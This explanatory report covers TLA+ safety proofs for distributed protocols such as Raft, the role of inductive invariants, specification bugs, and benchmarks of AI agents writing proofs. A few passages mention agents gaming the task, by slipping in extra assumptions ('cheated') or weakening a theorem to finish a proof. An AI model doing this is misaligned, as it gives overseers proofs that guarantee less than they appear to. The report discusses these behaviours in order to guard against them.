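# Safety Proofs for Distributed Protocols Written by AI Agents, and How to Check Them

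## Protocols, safety properties and machine-checked proofs

A distributed protocol is a set of rules that lets several computers, connected only by a network, act together, for example to agree on the order of transactions or on which machine is in charge. Databases and cloud storage depend on such protocols, and a mistake in one can destroy data. A machine-checked proof is an argument written in a formal language, which a program called a proof checker accepts only if it can establish every step. For protocols, the theorem is usually that the system never enters a certain forbidden state, whatever the machines and the network do.

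Experts have written such proofs by hand for years, with great effort. AI agents now write them too. An agent here is a language model that runs tools in a loop. It edits a proof file, runs the checker, reads the output and tries again. In *TLAPS-Bench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 70 theorems about the designs of real systems, and the best agent proved 31. Judging such a result requires knowing what these theorems state and what proving them involves.

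### Why protocols fail

Each machine in a distributed system works at its own pace. Messages can arrive late, twice, out of order or never, and a machine can crash between any two steps and restart with only what it had saved to disk. An interleaving is one order in which all these events can occur. Three machines that take ten steps each can interleave those steps in more than five trillion ways, even without lost messages or crashes. A flawed protocol may work correctly in nearly all of these interleavings.

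In *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015), engineers at Amazon Web Services describe a bug in the replication mechanism of DynamoDB, one of Amazon's databases. The engineer behind the mechanism had tested the code on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages, and had stress-tested it on real hardware for long periods. He had also written detailed informal proofs, which turned up several other bugs. He then described the design in TLA+, a mathematical language for specifying concurrent and distributed systems, and used a program to search through its possible runs. The search found the bug, which could lose data. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed it, and the shortest run that triggers it has 35 steps.

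Even very rare events happen often at this scale. Amazon's storage service S3 was already handling 1.1 million requests a second when the engineers wrote, and at that rate an event with a one-in-a-billion chance per request happens about every quarter of an hour. Rare faults still cause outages. AWS said the root cause of its October 2025 outage was a latent race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order. The fault was in the system that manages DynamoDB's network addresses, and it left the address record for a whole region empty.

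### Raft in outline

*In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) introduced Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of one list of commands, the log, on several servers, typically five. Raft was designed to be easier to understand than Paxos, an older protocol for the same job. It divides time into numbered terms. Each server is a follower, a candidate or a leader, and all servers start as followers. A follower that hears nothing from a leader for a while raises its term number by one, becomes a candidate, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes. Each server votes for at most one candidate in a term, and a candidate with votes from a majority becomes leader. Any two majorities of the same cluster share at least one server, which can vote only once per term, so no term has two leaders, though a term may have none if the votes split.

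The leader takes commands from clients, appends each to its log as an entry stamped with the current term, and sends the entry to the followers. Once a majority of servers store an entry from the leader's own term, the entry is committed, which means that servers may execute it and no later failure may undo it. To protect committed entries, a server refuses to vote for any candidate whose log is less up to date than its own. The log whose last entry has the higher term is more up to date; if the terms are equal, the longer log is. An entry from an earlier term is not committed just because a majority of servers store it. Ongaro and Ousterhout show a run in which a later leader overwrites such an entry. Raft therefore commits old entries only indirectly, by committing a newer entry that comes after them.

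### The protocol model and its properties

A proof about Raft requires a mathematical description of Raft. In TLA+ that description is a state machine, which this report calls a protocol model to distinguish it from a language model. The protocol model has variables, and a state is an assignment of values to them. The condition `Init` specifies which states the system may start in, and the condition `Next` specifies which steps it may take.

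Cheng and colleagues give a simplified model of the version of Raft used in etcd, a widely deployed data store. Its variables include each server's role, its current term and the set of servers that have voted for it. `Init` makes every server a follower in term zero with no votes. `Next` is a choice among actions. `Timeout(i)` turns server `i` into a candidate, adds one to its term and clears its votes. `BecomeLeader(i)` turns a candidate into a leader if it has votes from a quorum, which in Raft means a majority. Each action relates the values before a step to the values after it, which TLA+ marks with a prime, as in `currentTerm'`.

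`Next` does not fix which action comes when. Any follower may time out at any moment, however healthy the leader. That looks unrealistic, but it means the model covers every timing and every interleaving at once, with no clock in it. The whole protocol then fits in one formula:

```
Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_vars
```

Here `==` means "is defined as", `/\` means "and", and `[]` means "always". The formula describes the runs that begin in an `Init` state and in which every step either satisfies `Next` or leaves the variables unchanged. TLA+ calls an infinite sequence of states a behaviour, and it represents a system that halts as repeating its last state forever.

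Now the forbidden state. Cheng and colleagues define `LeaderUniqueness` as the condition that two leaders in the same term must be the same server. The theorem to prove is

```
Spec => []LeaderUniqueness
```

which means that in every behaviour the model allows, the condition holds in every state. Put any other condition `P` in its place and the result, `Spec => []P`, is the standard form of a safety theorem. The general definition of a safety property comes from Leslie Lamport, the computer scientist who created TLA+. Lamport (2019), in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, counts a property as a safety property if any behaviour that violates it already does so within some finite opening stretch. One can always point to the place where things went wrong.

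A liveness property, such as "some server eventually becomes leader", is one that no finite run can refute, because the event could still happen later. A refinement theorem establishes that an abstract model allows every behaviour of a more detailed model, once the detailed model's variables are translated into the abstract model's.

Safety is easier to prove than liveness, but it is also a weaker guarantee, since a system that never does anything is safe. *The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2026) includes an exercise in which a typo stops a model from taking any step, and the safety check still passes. Raft's designers also separated safety from availability, for practical reasons. They required that safety never depend on timing, but accepted that availability must. For example, if servers crash faster than they can exchange messages, no candidate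 stays up long enough to win an election.

### Model checking and proof

TLC, the standard model checker for TLA+, found the DynamoDB bug. A model checker takes a finite instance of the model, for example one with three servers and a small range of values. It starts from the initial states, works out every state one step away, then every state one step from those, and continues until there are no new states. If it reaches a state that violates `P`, it prints the run that led there. This run is called a counterexample, and an engineer can read it to see the mistake.

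Mészáros and colleagues use a leader election among three computers as an example. The model has 38 states, and TLC visits them all and finds none with two leaders. If one rule is changed so that a computer can vote twice, TLC returns a six-step run that ends with two leaders. Larger models are harder to check because the number of states grows quickly. With nine computers, even this toy model has more than a million states, and Amazon's engineer needed a cluster of ten machines to check DynamoDB.

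The result also applies only to the instance checked, so a clean run with three servers does not, strictly, establish anything about five. *IronFleet* (Hawblitzel, Howell et al., 2015) describes such a result as confidence rather than proof, and adds that the confidence depends on how wisely someone chose the parameters. In practice, small instances expose a lot of bugs, so they are a good place to start even if the goal is a proof. The worked example in *TLA Proofs* (2016) uses TLC first and then gives the proof.

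A deductive proof covers all instances of a protocol at once because it treats the set of servers as an unknown of any size and argues from the definitions. The TLA+ Proof System (TLAPS) splits a written proof into small claims and uses automated provers to establish each one. Protocol designers have long published proofs on paper, but protocols have many tedious cases, and people skip them. The designers of Chord, a protocol for locating data across many machines, published it as provably correct. When the researcher Pamela Zave ran an abstract version through a model checker, she found that none of its published invariants held.

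### Inductive invariants

An invariant is a condition that holds in every state the system can reach. A model with unboundedly many servers and terms has infinitely many reachable states, so a proof cannot go through them one by one. It uses induction over steps instead. Lamport (2018), in *Using TLC to Check Inductive Invariance*, sets out the method: to prove that `P` always holds, find a condition `Inv` that satisfies

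1. `Init => Inv`: every initial state satisfies `Inv`.
2. `Inv /\ Next => Inv'`: a step from any state that satisfies `Inv` leads to a state that satisfies `Inv`.
3. `Inv => P`: every state that satisfies `Inv` also satisfies `P`.

`Inv` is true at the start by the first condition, and no step can make it false by the second, so it is true in every reachable state. By the third condition, `P` is true in those states too. A predicate that satisfies the first two conditions is called an inductive invariant. It lets people reason about a single step between two states instead of whole runs.

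The catch is in the word "any" in the second condition. It covers every state that satisfies `Inv`, including states the system can never reach. Take a model with one variable:

```
Init == x = 0
Next == x' = x + 2
```

The reachable values are 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, so the safety property "x is not 7" is true. But it is not inductive, because 5 satisfies it and one step from 5 leads to 7. The system never reaches 5, but the second condition may use only what `Inv` contains, and "x is not 7" does not rule out 5.

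We can fix this by adding the reason the property is true, which is that x is even. Zero is even, an even number plus 2 is even, and no even number is 7, so all three conditions now hold, and each takes a line to check. Just excluding 5 as well would not work, because 3 leads to 5, so we would have to exclude 3, then 1, then −1, and over the integers this never ends.

The diagram in Surfing Complexity's *inductive invariants* (2018) shows the general situation as three nested regions. The reachable states are in the innermost region, the states that satisfy the inductive invariant surround them, and the states that satisfy the original property surround those. In the toy example, 5 is only in the outer region, and a step from it leads to a state that violates the property. The value −4 is in the middle region. The system never reaches it, but because it is even, steps from it don't violate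 the property. An inductive invariant can be looser than the exact set of reachable states, which helps because nobody could write that set down for a real protocol.

`LeaderUniqueness` has the same defect as "x is not 7". In a cluster of three servers, a, b and c, all in term 5, the property holds if a is the leader with votes from a and c, and b is a candidate with votes from b and c. But `BecomeLeader(b)` is then a legal step, and it creates a second leader. Raft never reaches this state because c would have had to vote twice in the same term, but `LeaderUniqueness` does not constrain votes. The agent-written proof that Cheng and colleagues print therefore uses a stronger invariant, which adds that a quorum has voted for each leader and that no server votes for two candidates in the same term. Two leaders in the same term would share a voter, and since that voter voted for only one candidate,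 they must be the same server.

For election safety, this just makes the informal argument exact, but it is harder for most properties. Lamport writes that a useful invariant is seldom inductive as it stands, and that getting the inductive version right is hard even for experienced people. The specifications on which he tried a new checking method included three of his own, written years earlier, with invariants he had wrongly believed to be inductive.

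### What hand-written proofs cost

Two projects published a few months apart show how much human effort these proofs took. In the first, IronFleet, a Microsoft Research team built a replication library based on Paxos and a key-value store that spreads its data over several machines, and proved both correct down to the running code. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in automated verifier. Hawblitzel and colleagues estimate that developing the method and both systems took about 3.7 person-years. They wrote 39,253 lines of proof for 5,114 lines of implementation, a ratio of nearly eight to one. Apart from unverified parts such as the client, both systems worked the first time anyone ran them.

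Much of that proof covers the implementation, general-purpose libraries and liveness rather than protocol safety. For the Paxos library, proving that the protocol refines its abstract specification took 3,379 lines, and proving liveness (that it eventually answers its clients) took another 7,869.

The second project is closer to the subject because it verifies Raft. In *Planning for Change in a Formal Verification of the Raft Consensus Protocol* (2016), Woos, Wilcox and colleagues proved the safety of their own Raft implementation in Verdi, a framework for verified distributed systems inside the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq. The implementation has 530 lines and the proof about 50,000. An earlier version of the proof had only about 5,000 lines, but it assumed several nontrivial invariants of Raft, which the other 45,000 lines prove. The result does not cover liveness, changes to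 the set of servers, or the trimming of old log entries.

The proof was large because it had 90 invariants that depended on one another. Strengthening one invariant to prove it often broke the proofs of others. When the team changed plans while proving its first Raft invariant, it had to update nearly every line of the proof so far. Woos and colleagues spent roughly 18 months developing techniques to limit the effects of such changes, and report that before they had them, they spent most of their time on rework. The techniques helped when the team later swapped the order of two function calls to fix a performance bug. Repairing the proofs of 85 invariants took about three hours, and the other five took about three more.

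That is the effort it took specialists, some of whom were building the tools as they went. Most engineers never attempted a proof. Murat Demirbas of MongoDB, a co-author of *TLAPS-Bench*, wrote in a 2026 post of the same name on the blog Metadata that "almost everyone model checks and almost nobody proves", and that he had avoided TLAPS for years because he thought it was too hard. According to the post, this changed in the past year. Agents now prove Paxos and even Byzantine Paxos, a variant that tolerates machines that send false information, and *TLAPS-Bench* no longer includes either in its active set because they are too easy.

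## Stating the protocol and the property, and finding mistakes in them

Before an agent can start on a proof, someone has to fix the protocol model, the property, and the assumptions under which the property should hold. In TLAPS-Bench these sit in read-only files, and the agent can edit only one further file, where it writes its definitions, helper lemmas and proofs. (An agent that slips in an assumption of its own has cheated, a problem for a later section.)

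The proof checker takes these inputs as given. If they contain a mistake, the theorem may be false, and the agent can spend days looking for a proof that doesn't exist. Or the theorem may be true but mean much less than its readers think.

### From model-checker settings to a theorem

Assumptions are the easiest part to overlook, because people who use a model checker often don't write them down as assumptions. A TLA+ model usually has constants, such as the set of servers. The model checker, TLC, needs a concrete value for each, which the user sets in a separate configuration file. Some values only keep the search small. Others switch parts of the protocol on or off, so the property may depend on them, but the file doesn't mark which values are which.

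MongoDB's model of distributed transactions has settings of both sorts. The property is snapshot isolation, which requires, among other things, that each transaction reads from one consistent snapshot of the database. TLC only ever saw the model with the settings in the configuration file. A proof treats constants as unknowns, so without that file the theorem would also cover settings under which transactions ignore write conflicts, and nobody expects snapshot isolation there. Cheng and colleagues therefore copied the relevant settings into the proof task:

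```
ASSUME SnapshotConfiguration ==
  /\ RC = "snapshot"
  /\ IgnorePrepareBlocking = "false"
  /\ IgnoreWriteConflicts = "false"
```

Some specifications state their properties outright, but others required a similar search. For OpenAddressing, a model of a hash table, the property `Sorted` appeared only in the TLC configuration. For Cahill's serializable snapshot isolation, a database protocol, the requirement was in a comment. Each property became a theorem of the form `Spec => []P`.

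The team also translated some models from Ivy, another verification language, and rewrote a definition in the MongoDB model that TLAPS expanded incorrectly. Then they removed everything the theorems did not depend on, including comments and existing proofs. Any of these edits could change what a theorem means. The evidence that the Ivy translation preserved the meaning, for example, is a TLC run on a finite instance.

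### The 46 issues

While preparing the tasks, Cheng and colleagues found 46 issues in the specifications, and 35 of them now have fixes. These were not neglected drafts, as most of the specifications had already gone through heavy model checking. The paper describes nine of the issues:

| Specification | Where the mistake was | What was wrong | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| etcd Raft | Property | Leader completeness used the wrong term number | Fixed |
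| OpenAddressing | Missing assumption | With a single fingerprint, a hash calculation divides by zero | Fixed by requiring at least two |
| MongoDB | Model | One transaction could start at two routers with different read timestamps | Fixed |
| MongoDB | Model | The list of variables left out five of the 25 | Fixed |
| HashiCorp Raft | Model | Followers acknowledged their whole log, not just the part they had copied from the leader | Fixed |
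| Sailfish | Model | Correct nodes accepted a malicious leader's proposal without the required evidence | Fixed |
| SlateDB log | Model | A late write could hide the loss of data during recovery | Repaired for the benchmark; no response from the maintainers |
| Walgit log | Model | Overlapping cases let recovery skip a checkpoint and omit committed data | Reported; no response |
| B-tree | Model | No action splits an inner node, so an insertion can get stuck | Acknowledged, not repaired |

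Seven of the nine are faults in the model. The team picked the nine as representative, so the proportions are only a rough guide to the other 37.

The missing MongoDB variables were a small mistake, but they changed which steps the specification allows. `[][Next]_vars` allows `Next` steps and any step that leaves `vars` unchanged. If `vars` lists only 20 of the 25 variables, a step can leave those 20 unchanged and set the other five to any values. TLC computes successor states from `Next`, so it never explores such steps, but a proof has to cover them. TLC didn't find the Walgit fault for a different reason. When several branches of a TLA+ `CASE` expression apply, the language doesn't specify which one to use. TLC's default order happened to hide the violation, which appeared once the branches were reordered.

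### etcd Raft: a wrong property

Raft's leader completeness property is that once an entry is committed in some term, every leader of a later term has that entry in its log. The etcd specification went through every committed entry `entry`, at position `idx` in some server's log, and every current leader `l`, and required this:

```
currentTerm[l] > entry.term => log[l][idx] = entry
```

In words: if the leader's term is higher than the term stamped on the entry, the leader must have the entry at the same position. But the stamp gives the term in which a leader created the entry, and Raft may commit it much later. Three servers are enough to see the problem:

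1. Server a leads term 2 and adds an entry x to its own log. No other server receives it.
2. Server c wins term 3 with votes from b and c, neither of which has x.
3. The network cuts c off. Server a wins term 4 with votes from a and b, but c hears nothing of this and still acts as the leader of term 3.
4. Server a adds a new entry y and copies both x and y to b. A majority now stores y, which commits y and, with it, x.

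Now x is a committed entry with the stamp 2, and c is a leader in term 3 that doesn't have x. The formula is false, even though Raft behaved correctly. Raft committed x in term 4, so the property applies only to leaders of term 5 and later. The counterexample the agent reported, on the full etcd model, has 47 steps.

No amount of computing power would have produced a proof of this theorem. Cheng and colleagues replaced the property with one that uses two records. `commitHistory` stores the term and the committed part of the log whenever a server's commit index advances, and `electionHistory` stores each leader's term and log at the moment of its election. For every commit record `c` and every election record `e`, the new property requires that a leader elected in a later term start with everything committed by then:

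```
c.term < e.term => IsPrefix(c.entries, e.entries)
```

The records are there because a safety property in TLA+ can directly describe only a single state or a single step (Wayne, 2026, *What TLA+ can and can't check*). To compare two distant moments, such as a commit and a later election, the model needs extra variables that record the first one. These variables should only store information, because if an action's conditions depended on them, the repair would change the protocol as well as the property.

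### SlateDB: a wrong model

SlateDB is a database that keeps its data in cloud object storage. It records each change in a write-ahead log, which it replays after a restart to rebuild its data. Only one writer should be active at a time. A new writer takes over by claiming a higher number, called an epoch, and writing a marker called a fence into the log. It then replays the log and becomes ready. A garbage collector deletes log entries that a saved snapshot already covers.

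One of the four properties, `ConsistentMachineData`, requires that a ready writer's data match the sequence of written values from the beginning, with no gaps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working as the agent, proved one of the four and submitted a 58-step run that violates this one. In outline:

1. Writer w1 is ready. Writer w2 picks log position 2 for its fence, but before it claims its epoch, w1 writes value v1 at position 2 and v2 at position 3.
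2. Writer w2 claims epoch 2 and passes a check, then stalls before it writes the fence.
3. Writer w3 claims epoch 3, writes its fence at position 4 and starts to replay the log, but pauses before it reads position 2.
4. Writer w4 claims epoch 4, writes its fence at position 5, replays everything and saves a snapshot that contains v1 and v2.
5. The garbage collector deletes the entry at position 2. The one at position 3 is still there.
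6. Writer w2 wakes up and writes its fence at position 2, which is now empty.
7. Writer w3 resumes. It skips the fence at position 2, reads v2 at position 3 and becomes ready with only v2.

The value v1 is missing from w3's data, and w3 can't detect this because position 2 contains an ordinary fence. The repair adds an action to the model. After replaying, a writer reloads the log's metadata and stops if a newer writer has taken over, as w4 has here. Astra proved all four properties, unchanged, on the repaired model. Whether the real database can lose data this way depends on how closely the model matches the code.

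This run needs four writers, so a TLC check with three would have missed it. MongoDB's model check did miss a violation for a similar reason. Its configuration had only one router, the server through which clients reach the database. An agent found that the model let a transaction start at two routers with different read timestamps, so that it read from two different snapshots. The check could not have found this with one router, however long it ran. In the corrected model, a transaction starts only after a check of all the routers.

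### What a counterexample settles

In TLAPS-Bench, an agent succeeds on a task either by proving the theorem or by submitting a run that violates it. This rule is sensible when many of the theorems have never been proved. It also lets the agent succeed honestly when a theorem is false. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out that an agent rewarded only for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. A counterexample is easy to check, since a program can replay it step by step against the model. Nine of the failed attempts in the benchmark's evaluation were incorrect counterexamples.

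A valid counterexample shows that the model, the property and the assumptions conflict, but not which of them to change. The benchmark team changed the property for etcd and the model for SlateDB. They could also have removed the SlateDB violation by weakening the property to allow gaps in the data, and TLAPS would have accepted a proof of the weaker property too. Someone has to know what the protocol is for in order to choose correctly. This was easy for etcd because the Raft paper defines leader completeness in plain words, but many systems have no such document.

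### Vacuous theorems

The B-tree in the table has a different problem, which is that an insertion can get stuck. Its five safety theorems still hold, because a stuck system takes no step that could violate them. In the extreme case, a theorem is what logicians call vacuous, meaning that it is true for reasons that have nothing to do with the protocol.

Contradictory assumptions have this effect because anything follows from them. In an example from Tolmach and Klaus, a program that translates informal arguments into Lean, a proof assistant, was given a deliberately wrong step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The program declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false conclusion became provable. The same thing happens in TLA+ if no choice of constants satisfies the `ASSUME` statements. Finding one set of values that satisfies them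 all rules this out, and TLC can evaluate the assumptions for those values.

A model can also allow too few behaviors. `LeaderUniqueness` constrains only states that have leaders. If a typo in `BecomeLeader` made its conditions impossible to meet, no server would ever become leader, so the theorem would be true and easy to prove.

The natural test is to ask whether the model can elect a leader at all. TLA+ can't state this directly. As Wayne explains, a TLA+ property has to be true of every behaviour taken by itself, and "some behaviour reaches a leader" isn't that kind of statement. The way around this is to give TLC the opposite claim and hope that it fails:

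```
NoLeader == \A i \in Server : state[i] # Leader
```

Here `#` means "is not equal to". If the model works, TLC reports a violation, and the counterexample is a run that elects a leader. For Raft, the same check is worth running for a committed entry, a second leader in a later term, and an old entry that is committed late, which is where the etcd property was wrong. A small instance is enough, because one run shows that something is possible. If TLC finds no violation, the instance may be too small, or the model may be broken.

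It also helps to break the model on purpose, for example by letting servers vote twice, as in the toy election earlier. If the property still holds, either it is too weak or the model never reaches the states where it matters.

These problems are common, at least when language models write the specification. In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) gave models English descriptions of 100 systems and ran TLC on the models' specifications. The three strongest models made 300 attempts in total, and 30 passed. Nine of those 30 never leave their initial state, and nine more passed only a check that variables have the right types. That leaves 12 meaningful passes, or 4% of the attempts.

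The paper also reports a stricter figure of 1.7%, which is hard to interpret. To get it, the paper replaces each checked invariant with `TRUE` and counts the original pass as meaningful only if TLC now fails. But a run that passes with the real invariant should also pass with `TRUE`, unless the model uses the same definition somewhere else. The test would normally reject a good invariant, so 4% is the better number.

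### How well language models write specifications

Headline scores on *TLA+-Bench* are also low. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote valid TLA+ 87% of the time, but only 16% of its specifications passed TLC. Mismatched names account for 64% of the strongest models' failures, because the models never saw the TLC configuration, which requires particular names for constants and formulas. In a specification of a simple clock, for example, the model called the main formula `Spec` where the configuration required `HC`. Giving Opus 4.5 the names raised its score to 26%. The three strongest models together passed 25% of the time on basic specifications, but only 2% of the time on harder ones.

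These numbers are weak evidence about current agents, because each model had a single attempt and no tools, and all date from 2025 or earlier. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) reports even lower numbers. With the most successful of four prompting methods, 8.6% of outputs passed TLC. But most of the models were open-weight, many of them small, and the other three methods scored zero because of set-up failures such as missing modules.

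Modelling a real system from its source code is harder. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang et al., 2025) set this task for eleven systems and scored the results on syntax, whether TLC could run them, conformance (whether recorded runs of the real code fit the model) and invariants. Among the mid-2025 language models tested with a plain prompt, only Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a syntactically valid model of etcd's Raft code, and its conformance score was below 8%. According to the blog emptysqua.re, the prompt had already listed which actions to model and which to leave out, and a person who had got that far would have done most of the work. Across the benchmark, the generated models violated 8.3% of the safety properties and 41.9% of the liveness properties.

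The team later reran the benchmark with newer models, and SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* gives the results as of May 2026. Syntax scores were close to 100%, but the average was about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. Gemini 3.1 reached 81% on invariants.

When asked for a specification of etcd's Raft, Claude produced the one from the appendix of the Raft paper, with very little about etcd in it. In ZooKeeper, a coordination service, each server keeps only the latest vote from each other server, overwriting the previous one. Claude Sonnet's model of ZooKeeper kept every vote, so a vote count could reach a result that the real code never would. A proof about either model might be valid, but it wouldn't show that the real system is safe.

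Tools and feedback help a lot. In *RFC2TLA+*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 model internet protocols from the official documents that define them. GPT-5.1 could build a model only through a fixed set of operations, such as adding a state or a transition. A program checked each operation and later turned the result into TLA+. For 14 protocols, 36 of 42 runs on the original documents passed TLC. The team then planted flaws in the documents, and TLC caught 69 of 84. Planting flaws tests an invariant much better than replacing it with `TRUE`. The team also found mistakes in the hand-made models used for comparison, such as a TCP model that lacked a transition used in closing a connection.

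The strongest results come from Specula, a system in which agents write both the model and the invariants from a system's code. The agents compare the model with recorded runs of the code, let TLC search for violations, and try to reproduce each violation in the real system. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems, all reproduced in the code. Developers had confirmed 68 of the 89 bugs reported to them. Specula also gets full marks for conformance and invariants on SysMoBench.

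This is impressive, but bug finding tolerates errors in the model better than proof does. If a faulty model produces a false alarm, the attempt to reproduce the bug fails and only some time is lost. A proof about a faulty model gives no sign of the fault. The HashiCorp Raft model in TLAPS-Bench came from Specula, and it still contained the acknowledgement mistake in the table above, which the real code does not make.

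Choosing the property is even harder. The Specula team found that agents working on well-known protocols often use textbook invariants, even where the code deliberately departs from the textbook. For example, MongoDB's replication follows Raft, but operators can configure it to report an entry as committed once a majority of servers have it in memory, before it is on disk. Raft's usual durability invariant intentionally doesn't hold in this configuration. Specula inferred this from the code's revision history and wrote a weaker invariant.

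Even then, someone has to read the formulas and not just the comments. The comment on Specula's durability invariant for etcd is "Any committed entry is on a majority's durable storage". The formula below it, `commitIndex[s] <= durable_storage[s]` for every server `s`, compares each server's commit index only with that server's own storage, so it can be true when just one server has the entry on disk.

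## Finding an inductive invariant

A proof needs an invariant `Inv` to link the protocol model to the property. Checking a proposed invariant is mostly routine work, with one case for each action of the protocol, and automated provers can do much of it. Proposing one requires an idea about why the protocol is safe. In *Scenario Proofs for Verification of Distributed Protocols*, Ang, Pîrlea and Mathur (2026) call proposing an invariant the central difficulty of the method. They attribute the difficulty to the unreachable states that the invariant must exclude, because designers think about runs that could happen.

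Most benchmarks for machine-written proofs don't require agents to find an inductive invariant for a whole protocol. Demirbas points out that they either supply the intermediate invariants or ask only for a loop invariant inside one function. In one of the Raft proofs in the next section, Claude also started with a ready-made invariant of twelve lemmas. In TLAPS-Bench, agents get the model and the theorem and have to find the rest, including the invariant.

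### Leader uniqueness with five servers

Suppose five servers, a to e, are all in term 5, and a majority is three. Server a is the leader, with votes from a and e. Server b is a candidate with votes from b, c and d. There is only one leader, so `LeaderUniqueness` holds, and nobody has voted twice. But b has a majority, so `BecomeLeader(b)` is a legal step, and it creates a second leader in term 5.

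A state like this, which satisfies the candidate invariant but can reach a state that doesn't in one step, is a counterexample to induction. It means that the candidate invariant leaves out something Raft guarantees, and it is not evidence of a bug in Raft. Here node a is leader with two votes, which Raft never allows, so we add a majority clause, which requires every leader to hold votes from a majority.

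That excludes the state, but if d has also voted for a, both servers have real majorities and the same problem occurs, as in the earlier three-server example. So we also need a one-vote clause: each voter votes for at most one candidate in any term.

With both clauses in place, `BecomeLeader(b)` is safe. If a leads with votes from at least three of the five servers and b is about to become leader with at least three, then at least 3 + 3 − 5 = 1 server voted for both. By the one-vote clause, a and b must then be the same server.

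An argument on paper could stop here, but an inductive proof must also show that every step preserves the new clauses, and the one-vote clause fails this test. Suppose a leads with votes from a, d and e, b has votes from b and c, and a message in which d grants b its vote for term 5 is still on the network. All the clauses hold, since they constrain only votes that a server has already collected. When the message arrives, b counts the vote, and d has then voted for two candidates.

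Even when extended to votes in transit, the clause doesn't constrain the voter's own records. Suppose the network is empty, but d, whose vote a has counted, has no record of voting in term 5. If b requests its vote, d will vote again. The same can happen if d is still in term 4, because it will enter term 5 with its vote unused. And if d has recorded its vote in memory but not on disk, a crash erases the record, and d can vote for b after it restarts.

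### Votes as ballots

GPT-6 Astra's accepted proof for the etcd Raft model, which Cheng and colleagues print in simplified form, closes these gaps with one definition. A ballot is a triple of voter, term and candidate. The definition collects ballots from every place where the Raft model stores a granted vote: responses pending at the voter, responses released to the network, and the vote sets of current candidates and leaders. It excludes followers' vote sets, which makes sense because a server that steps down into a newer term may still hold votes from the old one.

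The one-vote clause then becomes a single formula over all ballots, where `b[1]` is the voter, `b[2]` the term and `b[3]` the candidate:

```
AgAgreement == \A b, c \in AgBallots :
  b[1] = c[1] /\ b[2] = c[2] => b[3] = c[3]
```

Because of this, the arrival of a message can't make the formula false. When b counts d's vote, the ballot appears in a new place, but it was already in the set. If d had also voted for a, the formula would have been false before the message arrived.

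Two further clauses tie each ballot to the voter's records. For a pending ballot, the voter's term in memory must be at least the ballot's term, and if the two are equal, the vote in memory must be for the ballot's candidate. For a ballot the voter has sent, the same must be true of the term and vote on disk. A voter that crashes before saving its vote loses it, but no candidate can have counted that vote, because the ballot was still pending. Once the voter has sent the ballot, the record on disk survives a crash and prevents a second vote.

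Astra proved with one lemma per action that the protocol preserves this invariant. The theorem itself then needs only the overlap of majorities.

### When the counterexample doesn't suggest the repair

In the Raft example, each counterexample more or less shows which fact is missing. Ang and colleagues work through a protocol where the counterexamples don't show this. Nodes with distinct IDs form a ring, and each sends its ID to the next node. A node passes on any ID larger than its own and discards smaller ones. A node that gets its own ID back becomes leader, and the property to prove is that at most one node ever becomes leader.

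A reasonable first invariant is that any leader, and any node that has received its own ID, has the largest ID in the ring. This is not inductive, because it allows a state in which a node without the largest ID is about to receive its own ID from its neighbour. We could add that only the node with the largest ID can be about to receive its own ID. That is true, but as with "x is not 7", it only moves the problem back one step, to a state in which the ID is on its way to the neighbour.

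The clause that works covers an ID's whole path. If an ID is on its way to some node, then every node it has passed since its origin has a smaller ID. Like "x is even" in the toy example, this clause rules out all the counterexamples at once, though it doesn't appear in any of them. Generalizing from a particular state to such a clause is the creative step.

Ang and colleagues think this loop is far from how designers reason, so they propose scenario proofs instead. The designer writes down representative runs and proves that every real run can be turned into one of them by reordering independent steps. The designer then needs to prove the safety property only along the representative runs. Ang and colleagues do this for six protocols, including the basic version of Paxos. Loops in a scenario still need invariants, so the method reduces the difficulty but doesn't remove it.

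### Testing a candidate first

A failed proof attempt is hard to interpret because the invariant may be wrong, or it may be fine and the prover ran out of time. A model checker is more helpful because it returns a concrete state as a counterexample, so it makes sense to run one before attempting the proof. This is Demirbas's favorite idea in the benchmark paper.

Agents in TLAPS-Bench can use TLC or Apalache, a second model checker for TLA+. Apalache doesn't list states one by one. It turns the question into a logical formula and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Testing an invariant takes three runs, one for each condition:

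| Condition | Start from | Steps | Meaning of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Init => Inv` | `Init` | 0 | `Inv` excludes a legitimate initial state |
| `Inv /\ Next => Inv'` | `Inv` | 1 | A step breaks some clause of `Inv` |
| `Inv => P` | `Inv` | 0 | `Inv` is too weak to imply the property |

The middle run has to use the candidate invariant as its initial condition. It is easy to start from `Init` by mistake, but that run visits only reachable states, so it can pass a candidate that is not inductive. For example, "x is not 7" passes however long the model runs from `Init`, but fails immediately if the run may start from 5.

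The TLAPS-Bench harness includes guidance on this point because agents often make the mistake without it. Astra still made the mistake on Cahill's snapshot isolation. It proposed an invariant and proved that the initial states satisfy it and that it implies serializability. It then tested the invariant with TLC, but only on simulated runs from `Init`. Astra did not prove the inductive step, and the tests gave no evidence that it could be proved.

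Runs from `Init` are still useful for catching clauses that are too strong. If a clause is false in a reachable state, adding other clauses cannot fix it, so it has to be removed. If a counterexample starts from an unreachable state, the invariant instead needs another clause that excludes that state. Even people in the field find this confusing. In October 2025 Weining Cao, a researcher at Nanjing University, wrote to the TLA+ mailing list about an invariant that earlier work claimed to have proved in TLAPS. Apalache had found a step from an unreachable state that broke the invariant, and Cao asked whether to treat this as a false alarm. Stephan Merz (2025), in *Apalache found counter-example for invariant that was claimed proved via TLC→TLAPS*, replied that an unreachable starting state indicates that the invariant is too weak. In the same thread, Igor Konnov (2025) confirmed that the starting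 state does not have to be reachable. Both also wanted to know whether one of the tools had a bug, since TLAPS should not accept a proof that such an invariant is inductive.

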